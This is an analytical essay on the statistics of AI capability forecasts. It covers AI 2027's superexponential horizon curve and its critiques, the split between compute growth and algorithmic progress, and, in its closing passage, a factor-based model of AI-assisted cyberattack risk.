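In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. A separate forecast supported it by estimating when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task a leading company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One version of this forecast extended METR's 80% horizons and gave a weight of about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

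The forecasters described this curve in words and in code. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out the equation. (titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist.) Let H₀ be the horizon at the start, T₀ the time the first doubling takes, and α the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the one before. The doublings take T₀, T₀(1 − α), T₀(1 − α)² and so on, so the time needed for n of them is

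t = T₀(1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)/α

Rearranging gives (1 − α)ⁿ = 1 − αt/T₀, and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − αt/T₀)/ln(1 − α)

After n doublings the horizon is H₀·2ⁿ, which equals

H(t) = H₀(1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative because 1 − α is less than 1. As t approaches T₀/α, the bracketed expression falls to zero and the horizon becomes infinite. Beyond that time the formula gives meaningless values.

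The forecast started with a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. With α = 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6 and the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. Here is the same start with and without the shrinking doubling time:

| Time since the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 2 years | 10 hours | 38 hours |
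| 3 years | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 3 years 9 months | 256 hours | Infinite |

After one year, the curves differ by about 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 came out roughly a year after the starting point, and METR's estimates of its 80% horizon range from 51 minutes to more than two hours, which is compatible with both curves. After two years, the curves differ by almost a factor of four, which would be easier to detect.

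titotal also pointed out that the date of infinity, T₀/α, doesn't depend on H₀. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon in the forecast's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because it thinks the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the systems already are, not on the date. This answers the objection. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the first must take about 16 years for the doubling time to be 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes. The horizon then becomes infinite after 163 years instead of less than four. The formula is therefore less absurd than the nanosecond test suggests, but α is still a guess,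 and the time until the horizon becomes infinite is inversely proportional to it.

### Curves that fit alike and part later

To test how well the data determine the trend's shape, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's horizons. The best fit of the AI 2027 formula had H₀ = 9.5 minutes, T₀ = 0.3855 years and α = 8.38%, so its horizon becomes infinite after 4.6 years, before 2030. In the other curve, the logarithm of the horizon is a quadratic function of time. Its doublings also get shorter, but their length never falls to zero, and its horizon is only a few months by 2030. The two curves fit the data almost equally well, which isn't surprising with only 11 data points.

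titotal then drew six curves, each of which someone could defend by giving a reason to ignore some of the data. The dates show when the 80% horizon reaches the levels that two of the AI 2027 forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic and Lifland, had chosen as their central estimates for a superhuman coder:

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Reaches 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
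| AI 2027 curve, with AI also speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the rate of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadratic logarithm | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal didn't endorse any of these. The first two now look wrong. In June 2026, even the 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol was only 11.3 hours by METR's standard method, and an 80% horizon of 1.5 months would be about 250 hours. The remaining four have not been tested as severely, and they still range from 2027 to never.

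### Guesses that looked like fits

AI 2027 had a second forecasting method, which the forecasters preferred. They started with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of research engineering tasks in machine learning, and predicted when AI systems would reach a score of 1.5, their estimate of the best human performance. They fitted a logistic curve to past scores but chose its ceiling of 2.0 themselves.

Early data rarely determine a ceiling, as in the growth example in the section on profile likelihood. When titotal let the computer choose the ceiling, the fitted curve had already almost levelled off. The forecasters reported that changing the ceiling made little difference, but they had tried only values between 1.75 and 2.25. All of these are above the target of 1.5, so the curve was bound to reach it, which it could never do with a ceiling of, for example, 1.4.

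The fit hardly affected the forecast. The curve put the date between early 2026 and early 2027 with 80% probability, but the simulations used the forecasters' own ranges, which were August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic and September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland. The AI Futures Project replied that human scores and METR's own estimates had informed the ceiling, and that forecasters should adjust a fitted trend when they have reason to distrust it. It agreed that the write-up should have been clearer about this, and removed RE-Bench from its next model.

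The forecast also relied on a hidden guess about how much AI speeds up AI research. It set the multiplier at about 1.1 for current systems and, in Lifland's version, at 8.5 for a superhuman coder. The code interpolated the logarithm of the whole multiplier, which gives 3.06 halfway. titotal extended the same equation back to 2022 and found that it made research slower than it would have been without AI. Lifland had meant to interpolate the logarithm of the gain above 1, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5. That gives a multiplier of 1.87 halfway and never falls below 1. Because both versions have the same endpoints, choosing between them requires evidence about the years in between or a backward check like titotal's.

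Correcting this interpolation moved the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. The group also made other corrections, most of them prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Together, the corrections moved the median of the horizon-based forecast with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

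titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on such models and should look for plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replied that people can't avoid assumptions about timing. Someone who decides to spend years at law school, for example, is betting that AI won't soon make the degree worthless. The forecasters think that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone, because others can inspect and correct the model.

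This forecast's history supports them on that point. Critics could find the interpolation error only because the guesses behind the forecast were published. But people had seen the August 2027 median before it was corrected by more than two years, and a correction that large is a reason to distrust the original's apparent precision. Publishing the guesses also doesn't supply the data that would replace them.

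### A plateau that didn't arrive

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that a slowdown is as plausible as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the 50% horizons of 15 leading systems, the latest from November 2025. The fit put the inflection point, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025. METR had fitted a logistic curve to earlier data and placed the inflection point far in the future.

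Part of the disagreement may come from how the fits weight errors. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. On that measure, missing a two-hour horizon by 10% counts 14,400 times as much as missing a one-minute horizon by 10%, so the last few systems almost entirely determine the fit. METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, where both errors count equally. The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the two fits minimise different errors.

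Later measurements provide a check on the fitted logistic curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so it can at most double after that. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, after horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. At that rate, the best horizon in June 2025, at the curve's inflection point, was about an hour and a half, so the curve's ceiling must be close to three hours, well below the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

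The fit does not include Opus 4.5. METR's estimate for that model was already above the ceiling of about three hours, although the 95% interval (1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes) included three hours. METR's different analyses have since given Claude Opus 4.6 between about seven and 12 hours, and the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol began at five hours even with cheating counted as failure. A plateau at about three hours in the length of tasks that AI systems can do is therefore no longer credible, but a later plateau is still credible because refitting the curve with the new horizons would raise the ceiling and delay the inflection point.

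Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies the effect of the underlying language model by the effect of training it to reason step by step before answering. Each effect follows its own logistic curve. They estimated that progress in the underlying models passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that progress in reasoning would do so in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026 and then falls below it.

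Horizons grew faster than in either forecast. A horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025, doubling every seven months, would reach just under four hours in July 2026. Five months before that date, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about three times as long. The comparison with METR's exponential is therefore a poor test of whether growth is slowing, because actual horizons rose above both curves before the curves diverged.

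Past data can't settle the question, as the mathematics of the two-part model shows. Ge and colleagues analysed a product of k logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, each curve grows almost exactly exponentially, so the product does too. Between the first and the last, growth slows steadily as one technology after another levels off, and then it stops. A technology still far from its inflection point looks exponential whether its ceiling is high or low. Past horizons also provide no data on technologies that nobody has invented. Ge and colleagues accept this. They say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that whether another breakthrough will come is a matter for experts in the field.

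### What the AI Futures Model takes from the trend

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier forecast with the AI Futures Model. The new model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, a system that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company.

The model measures progress in effective compute, the amount of computation a developer would need to match a system's performance using present-day training methods. Effective compute grows when developers use more computing power and also when they find better methods. The model works towards the date of an Automated Coder in these steps:

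1. Convert METR's trend over time into a trend over effective compute.
2. Extend that trend to the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and read off the effective compute required.
3. Assume that the share of coding tasks AI can do rises along a logistic curve and reaches 100% at that amount of effective compute.
4. Simulate the growth of computing power, research staff and automated work until effective compute gets there.

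The last step allows AI to speed up its own development, and lets forecasts slow down if companies can't keep adding computing power. METR's data enter mainly at the first step:

| Input | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Horizons of existing systems | METR's measurements |
| Current doubling time | METR's trend, adjusted by judgement |
| Change in difficulty from one doubling to the next | Judgement, with a weak check against past horizons |
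| Horizon needed for an Automated Coder | Judgement |
| How much AI already helps with coding | Judgement |
| Future computing power and staff | Projections |

Lifland's central estimate for the current doubling time was 5.5 months, slower than the recent trend, because he thought the recent speed might not last. He chose 125 years for the horizon an Automated Coder would need.

The forecasters say that only some of the parameter values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses, and they adjust the results afterwards. The model's median for an Automated Coder was 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, adjusted his own to 2030.

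The change from the old model to the new one shows how much depends on these choices. With median settings and superexponential growth, the predicted date of a superhuman coder moved about five years later. The group attributed only about 0.6 years of this to slower-than-expected growth in 80% horizons. About two years came from assuming less help from AI before full automation, one from modelling the computing power that experiments need, and one from lower projections of computing power and staff. The rest came from other parameter changes. Someone who saw only the median could mistake what was mostly a change in the equations for a large change in the evidence.

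### The growth factor and the required horizon

The doubling difficulty growth factor, d, has the greatest influence on the date. If the next doubling of the horizon takes progress of τ, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, the one after it takes dτ, the next d²τ, and so on. The horizon grows exponentially with progress when d is 1, faster than exponentially when d is below 1, and slower when d is above 1. This is the AI 2027 formula with d in place of 1 − α and effective compute in place of time.

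Kwa says that changing d can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on d's value. The size of the effect depends on the other settings. With Kokotajlo's settings, switching from superexponential to exponential growth delayed the forecast by five years, to 2034. When Kokotajlo also used the recent doubling time of about four months, the forecast with exponential growth was 2030.

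The data barely constrain d because its effect over a few doublings is small compared with the measurement error. At Lifland's central estimate of d = 0.92, the next three doublings take 1 + 0.92 + 0.85 = 2.77 times τ, about 8% less than the 3 times τ they take at d = 1. METR's intervals for a single system often extend by a factor of two, or one full doubling, in each direction.

The required horizon is structurally non-identifiable from horizon data because it doesn't appear in the curve. Someone who knew every future horizon exactly would still have to decide whether coding becomes fully automated at a horizon of one month, three years or 125 years. By contrast, d is only practically non-identifiable from the present data, since a long enough series of accurate horizons would determine it, assuming the formula is right.

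The two parameters interact. If an AI system now has an 80% horizon of one hour, and a working year has 2,000 hours, then the progress needed, in multiples of τ, is:

| Growth factor d | One-month requirement | Three-year requirement | 125-year requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 12.6 | 17.9 |
| 0.95 | 6.3 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| 0.92 | 5.7 | 8.1 | 9.7 |
| 0.85 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

With exponential growth, raising the required horizon from three years to 125 adds more than five units of progress. At d = 0.85 it adds only half a unit, because by then the horizon is growing rapidly towards infinity. The choice of requirement therefore matters unless a forecaster is confident of strongly superexponential growth, in which case it matters little. Opinions on the right value differ widely. Kwa considers even three years far more than is needed before coding stops being the main obstacle in AI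 research. Kokotajlo agrees that 125 years is excessive and uses a lower value than Lifland.

A forecaster may not be able to change the assumed trend without also changing the horizon threshold for automation, and the predicted date depends on both. Kokotajlo points out that, as he understands horizons, an exponential trend would never produce a system that beats people at tasks of every length. Someone who believes in an exponential trend must therefore mean something different by a long horizon, and might need a different threshold.

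The forecasters set d below 1 mainly for conceptual reasons. They expect AI to eventually outperform people at coding tasks of any length. Its horizon would then be infinite, which an exponential curve can't reach with a finite amount of progress. They also think very long tasks mostly require the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so a system that can do a one-year project will need to learn little more to do a two-year project.

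Critics have questioned whether the horizon will ever be infinite. If a system has a small constant chance ε of making an unrecoverable mistake in each hour of work, its chance of finishing a t-hour task is (1 − ε)ᵗ, and its 80% horizon is about 0.22/ε hours. Halving ε doubles the horizon, but the horizon is infinite only if ε is zero. If developers halve ε at regular intervals, the horizon's growth stays exponential. The forecasters reply that the horizon compares AI with people, and that a system much faster than any person could make many attempts in the time allowed and keep one that works.

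That reply works for tasks where the system can tell whether it has succeeded, but is weaker for other tasks. Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, the argument doesn't show when growth will start to depart from an exponential. Lifland's intuition was that this would happen at horizons of weeks to months. When he compared the formula with his guesses about the difficulty of different doublings, he found it too aggressive at short horizons, but he kept it because he had found nothing better that was equally simple.

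Future horizon measurements should narrow the range for d, especially if METR can test systems on tasks that take people weeks. Kokotajlo worries that METR won't be able to keep measuring, because each doubling makes the tasks and the human comparisons more expensive. If METR had to stop in 2027, just as the curves start to separate, forecasters might not be able to tell whether horizons were still growing steadily or heading for infinity.

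### Past uplift as a second constraint

Kwa suggested adding a second metric, the uplift that AI already gives to programmers and researchers. A model that predicts when AI will automate coding also implies how much uplift AI should have given in 2025 and 2026. If the implied uplift doesn't match the actual uplift, the forecaster can reject the parameter values that produced it. Unlike horizons, uplift bears directly on how capable a system must be to automate the work.

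In a simplified version, AI does a share f of the work without taking any human time. People do the remaining 1 − f, so the uplift is 1/(1 − f). An uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026 means f was 37.5%. Kwa assumed that f had been at most 20% a year earlier and that it follows a logistic curve. If f had been exactly 20%, its log-odds would have risen by about 0.88 in a year, from −1.39 to −0.51.

Kwa calculated that if the horizon grows exponentially and the log-odds of f rise in step with the logarithm of the horizon, f would reach 95% at a horizon of about 14 years, well below 125 years. This would move the latest dates for automation from 2049 to before about 2045. A faster rise in uplift would make them earlier still.

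The calculation is very sensitive to its two starting values. For simplicity, suppose that the log-odds keep rising at the same rate every year:

| Share automated, start of 2025 | Share automated, start of 2026 | Rise in log-odds per year | Years from 2026 to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37.5% | 1.69 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 37.5% | 0.88 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 44% | 1.16 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 37.5% | 0.34 | 10.3 |

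The third row is there because the figure of 1.6, which Kwa had taken from the AI Futures Project's website, was out of date. Lifland told him it should have been 1.8, which makes f about 44%. Both numbers were the forecasters' own estimates of how much AI was helping, not measurements, so using them to constrain the same forecasters' model would be partly circular. Kwa accepted that there was no hard data on uplift yet.

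Lifland doubted that uplift would give much tighter intervals than horizons do. He noted that little was known about uplift's current value or trend, and questioned whether a logistic curve was the right way to relate automation to uplift. Two points a year apart can't test that curve, so its shape matters as much here as the shape of the horizon trend does in the original forecast. The curve also assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the first.

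Uplift is also difficult to measure well. Writing for METR, Kwa explains that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI takes over, since a more capable system may fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix. Converting horizons into research speed would require records of how long people spend instructing the system, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. Kwa suggests collecting this data from screen recordings or coding software logs.

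After discussion, Kwa and Lifland agreed that forecasts based directly on uplift could plausibly be better than those based on horizons by the end of 2026, though they may not have agreed on how likely that was. For Kwa's test to work, researchers would need to measure uplift more than once with the same method, because the forecast depends on the change between measurements. In the table above, an error that changed the first year's figure from 20% to 30% would delay the forecast date of 95% automation by more than six years.

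## Separating compute growth from better algorithms

The AI Futures Model's effective compute combines computing power with better methods. To predict what happens when computing power grows more slowly, a forecaster needs to know how much each has contributed. Developers have improved methods and added computing power together for years, so the forecaster can infer little about the split from the trend.

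Let H be the time horizon of the best system and C the computing power, or compute, that its developer used to train it. Counting both in doublings, a simple model is

log₂ H = constant + θ·log₂ C + φt

where θ is the number of horizon doublings from each doubling of compute, and φ is the number that better algorithms add each year at constant compute. If compute grows steadily by g doublings a year, then log₂ C is itself a straight line in t, and

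log₂ H = constant + (θg + φ)t

The trend determines only the sum θg + φ, however long the steady growth continues.

Suppose horizons double three times a year and compute doubles twice. Each doubling of compute could yield 1.5 horizon doublings, with algorithms contributing nothing, or it could yield 0.5, with algorithms adding two horizon doublings a year. Both explanations fit past growth perfectly and give the same forecast as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate. If compute growth halves, the forecast is 1.5 horizon doublings a year in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

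Algorithmic progress may also depend on compute, because researchers need it to test their ideas. If halving the growth of compute also halves what algorithms add, the forecast returns to 1.5, even though θ is only 0.5:

| | Compute does everything | Algorithms improve regardless of compute | Algorithms improve in step with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon doublings per doubling of compute, θ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
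| Horizon doublings a year from algorithms so far | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total a year if compute growth halves | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Delay to a milestone 12 doublings away | 4 years | 0.8 years | 4 years |

Learning θ would therefore not be enough for a forecaster who expects compute to slow down.

### A forecast with proportional slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithms improve in step with compute. In their model, better algorithms multiply training compute by a factor A, which grows according to

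dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

where E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ is the return to that compute, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. It can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so it settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If experimental and training compute grow at the same rate, then

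growth rate of the horizon = θ(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

The forecaster doesn't need θ, λ or β separately, only the combination θ(1 + λ/β), which is past horizon growth divided by past compute growth. This works only because the model excludes the middle column of the table, an assumption that Whitfill and colleagues call contestable. It rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more compute. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth would still reduce horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them. That calculation uses the past growth of OpenAI's staff, so it doesn't cover AI systems taking over the research.

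The experimental evidence comes from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same algorithms and varied the compute. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation in log horizons within each combination of family and benchmark, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the developer had divided compute between model size and data. Most of these horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the Llama ones were measured less carefully than METR's usual estimates. The result supports a roughly constant θ over about four orders of magnitude of compute. It doesn't test the assumption that makes the delays so long, which is that algorithmic progress depends on compute.

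For future compute, they used OpenAI's spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies, because the 80% horizon is shorter to begin with and more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown. The family data also levelled off slightly at the top, and allowing for this lengthens the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

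*The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, notes that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. That counts against the idea that training compute alone drives progress. It is weaker evidence against Whitfill and colleagues, who assume that training uses only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, because the other nine tenths could have kept growing.

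### Comparing systems from the same year

Systems released at about the same time with different amounts of compute can separate θ from φ. If one system had four times the compute of another and the same algorithms, its horizon would be one doubling longer if θ is 0.5 and three doublings longer if θ is 1.5. Once θ is known, the trend would give φ. A contributor to the discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* says that more systems with unusual amounts of compute for their year would help such an analysis substantially. But developers have little reason to make new techniques work well with little compute, and techniques designed for large systems often do worse than older ones when scaled down. Small new systems can therefore make compute look more important than it is.

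Developers also choose how much compute to use, and may do so after seeing how good their algorithms are. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated from hundreds of published models that compute had contributed more than algorithms to overall improvement. They assumed that algorithms improve exponentially with time and are equally good at every developer in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out what happens if they aren't. In a simplified version,

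ln L = constant − β ln D − γY − βε

where L is the model's prediction error, D is the amount of training data, Y is the year, γ is the yearly improvement at constant data, and ε is how far a developer's algorithms are ahead of the average for that year. (β here is the return to data, not the β in the earlier equation.) The rate of algorithmic progress is γ/β.

Nobody observes ε, so if developers with better algorithms also use more data, the fit attributes part of the algorithms' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use less data because they are already ahead, the fit overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, the fit estimated true progress of 45% a year as 16.5% when the correlation between ln D and ε was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much developers are assumed to differ.

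Whitfill also notes that controlled experiments give a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 study's value was about 0.04. Using the higher value would divide the estimated rate of progress by nine. Whitfill presents this explicitly as a first pass, and selection probably can't account for the whole gap. The trend still fixes the sum of the two contributions, so a higher β also means a lower γ. In the simplified equation, a β of 0.37 would make γ negative unless datasets had grown by less than about 11% a year, and they grew much faster than that.

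Missing compute figures also make it harder to separate compute growth from better algorithms. Many developers don't publish how much compute they used, and published figures may leave out part of it. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. If an analyst counts only the small model's compute, distillation looks like a thirtyfold improvement in algorithms.

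### Six times a year, or anything from one to 50

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. In the model above, this requirement halves φ/θ times a year. In the hypothetical example, it stays constant if θ = 1.5, halves each year if θ = 1, and falls by a factor of 16 each year if θ = 0.5. An error in θ affects the estimate in two ways, because a smaller θ both attributes more of the horizon growth to algorithms and increases the compute needed for each horizon doubling.

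Ho and colleagues, who built the benchmark-based capability scale described earlier, tried to avoid the confounding by estimating the effect of compute within model families. They wrote capability as k·ln(compute) + b, estimated k from three families, each a generation of Meta's LLaMA models, and attributed the remaining growth at the frontier to b. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This factor ranged from one to 50 across the three families and their confidence intervals.

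Most of the differences between the families follow from the sum that the trend determines. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and the training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, which is 1.41 in natural logarithms. If compute contributes 1.41k, algorithms must contribute 0.55 − 1.41k, and the compute requirement falls by a factor of exp(0.55/k − 1.41):

| Family | k | Yearly fall estimated by Ho and colleagues | Yearly fall from the formula |
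|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 4× |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 5× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 24× |

Lowering k by 40% raises the estimate about fivefold. Ho and colleagues don't know why LLaMA 3.1 has such a low k, and kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it.

Their other methods show the confounding more directly. When they related capability to compute across all models and ignored release dates, k was 0.22 and the compute requirement fell by a factor of only 2.7 to 3.5 a year. They note that this k is too high because models with more compute also tend to have newer algorithms. A regression that included the release date gave a factor of 20 a year, which implies a k of about 0.12.

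The estimate of algorithmic progress also depends on the period studied. Whitfill and colleagues used horizons and a θ of 0.454 to estimate progress at 3.5 times a year, with an interval from about 2 to 37. Ho and colleagues estimated 20 times a year from the LLaMA 3.1 family, even though their conversion from capability to horizons turns their k for that family into a similar θ, about 0.44. Most of the difference comes from the trends used. With θ = 0.454 and compute growing 4.1-fold a year, a horizon doubling time of seven months implies algorithmic progress of about 3.3 times a year, and a doubling time of four months implies about 24.

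### Catching up with an earlier system

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of several scores on a public index, the researcher found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median slope was a 16-fold fall per year, and a mean with subjective weights was about 60-fold.

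Holding the score fixed removes the need for θ, but each line is based on only a few models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from this pair would imply that the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, each year. In the comments on the full version of the post, the researcher conceded that uncertain compute figures were a weakness, but replied that three score levels without the disputed models still gave reductions of 16 to 26 times a year. Another objection was that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. The researcher forecast a 20-fold reduction over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

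Catch-up progress could well be faster than frontier progress, because a follower can distil a leading model or copy a published method, and neither helps the leader go further. But weak identification alone is enough to produce most of the disagreement. Ho and colleagues used one definition throughout and still got a range from one to 50, which includes MIRI's median and nearly reaches its weighted mean. We therefore can't tell from the data how much faster catch-up progress is.

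### Old and new methods at several scales

Controlled training runs avoid the selection problem because the experimenter sets the compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of small language model at several compute levels: LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time; modern Transformers, the design behind current systems; and Transformers with several later improvements removed. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The later improvements gave much smaller gains, which hardly changed with scale.

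The advantage of a new method can therefore grow with compute, which the equation at the start of this section doesn't allow. Measured algorithmic progress can then continue for years even if no one invents a new method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers of one design, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow when measured against a plainer Transformer that needs twice the compute at every scale.

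The definition of algorithmic progress also starts to matter. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) distinguishes the extra compute that old algorithms need to match new ones from the compute that new algorithms save when matching old ones. Suppose two methods are equally good at some starting level of compute, and each tenfold increase then adds one point of capability with the old method and two with the new. At 100 times the starting compute, the old method has gained two points and the new one four. The old method would need another 100-fold increase to gain four points, but the new one could have gained two with a tenth of the compute. Progress is therefore a factor of 100 under the first definition and 10 under the second.

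Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, while the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimates 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the logarithm of their gain to the move from LSTMs to Transformers and to a better division of compute between model size and data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses larger figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, and compares a 21,400-fold gain under actual compute growth to a 155-fold gain at constant compute. At constant compute, efficiency would still have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven.

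These totals are much less certain than the experiments because they extend the measured curves by about five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap, and they took the effect of better data from other studies. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measure that effect by training model recipes from GPT-2 to the more recent OLMo-2 on datasets from 2019 to 2025. Testing different combinations of recipe and dataset separates their effects, even though developers improved both over the same years. Patel and Han caution against concluding from their result that the work on models hardly mattered.

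The most useful new runs would test each combination of old and new methods with old and new data, at much higher compute levels. They would need to measure both task performance and the error in predicting text, because a forecast of time horizons depends on how that error translates into task performance. Whitfill suggests another remedy, an outside event that changes a developer's compute but not the quality of its algorithms. A delayed delivery of chips might change compute in this way, as rainfall changed the supply of a crop. The delay would have to affect a training run whose algorithms were already settled, because a long shortage would also hold back the experiments that produce new algorithms.

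Training old and new methods side by side doesn't measure how much compute researchers needed to discover the new ones, so it can't separate the last two columns of the table. To separate them, forecasters would need to compare research teams working on similar problems with different compute budgets, or wait for compute growth to slow. In the hypothetical example, the two forecasts differ by one horizon doubling after a year, which is about the size of METR's error for a single system, and by two doublings after two years.

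## What a benchmark score determines in an AI risk model

A risk model starts from a capability and estimates how much harm it might lead to, usually by multiplying several factors. Suppose the expected yearly harm from one kind of cyberattack is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. The two hypothetical cases below have the same total harm:

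| | Many weak attempts | Few strong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 20 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 10% |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected yearly harm | $10 million | $10 million |
| Harm if a rule caps attempts at 20 | $2 million | $10 million |
| Harm if defences cap the chance of success at 2% | $10 million | $2 million |
| Harm if defences halve the chance of success | $5 million | $5 million |

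A model calibrated to total harm fits both cases perfectly, so it cannot show which of the two caps is better. As in the pancreatic cancer example, it can still predict the effect of halving the chance of success.

Counting successful attacks doesn't distinguish the two cases, since both average two a year. If attempts occur independently at a constant average rate, the number of successes has the same probability distribution in both. Only records that include failed attempts would separate the cases, and such records are rare. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) notes that attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes. Victims can report only the attacks they detect, and some keep quiet to protect their reputation.

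### Estimating each factor separately

That paper applies a method described in a companion paper, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Both came out in December 2025, and their lead author works at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose attack scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
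2. Break each scenario into factors.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose a benchmark as an indicator for each factor.
5. Ask experts what value the factor would take if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given benchmark task.
6. Combine the answers into a probability distribution for yearly harm.

The cyber paper covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. In each one,

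expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × p₁p₂…pₙ × damage per success

where each p is the chance of completing one step of the attack, given success at the step before. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics.

In one ransomware scenario, attackers break into a small or medium-sized business, copy and encrypt its data, and demand payment. Without AI, the estimated chances are about 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining higher privileges, 65% for spreading through the network, 80% for encrypting the data and 30% for getting paid. Their product is about 3%. If each estimate were 1.1 times its true value, the product would be about 1.77 times its true value.

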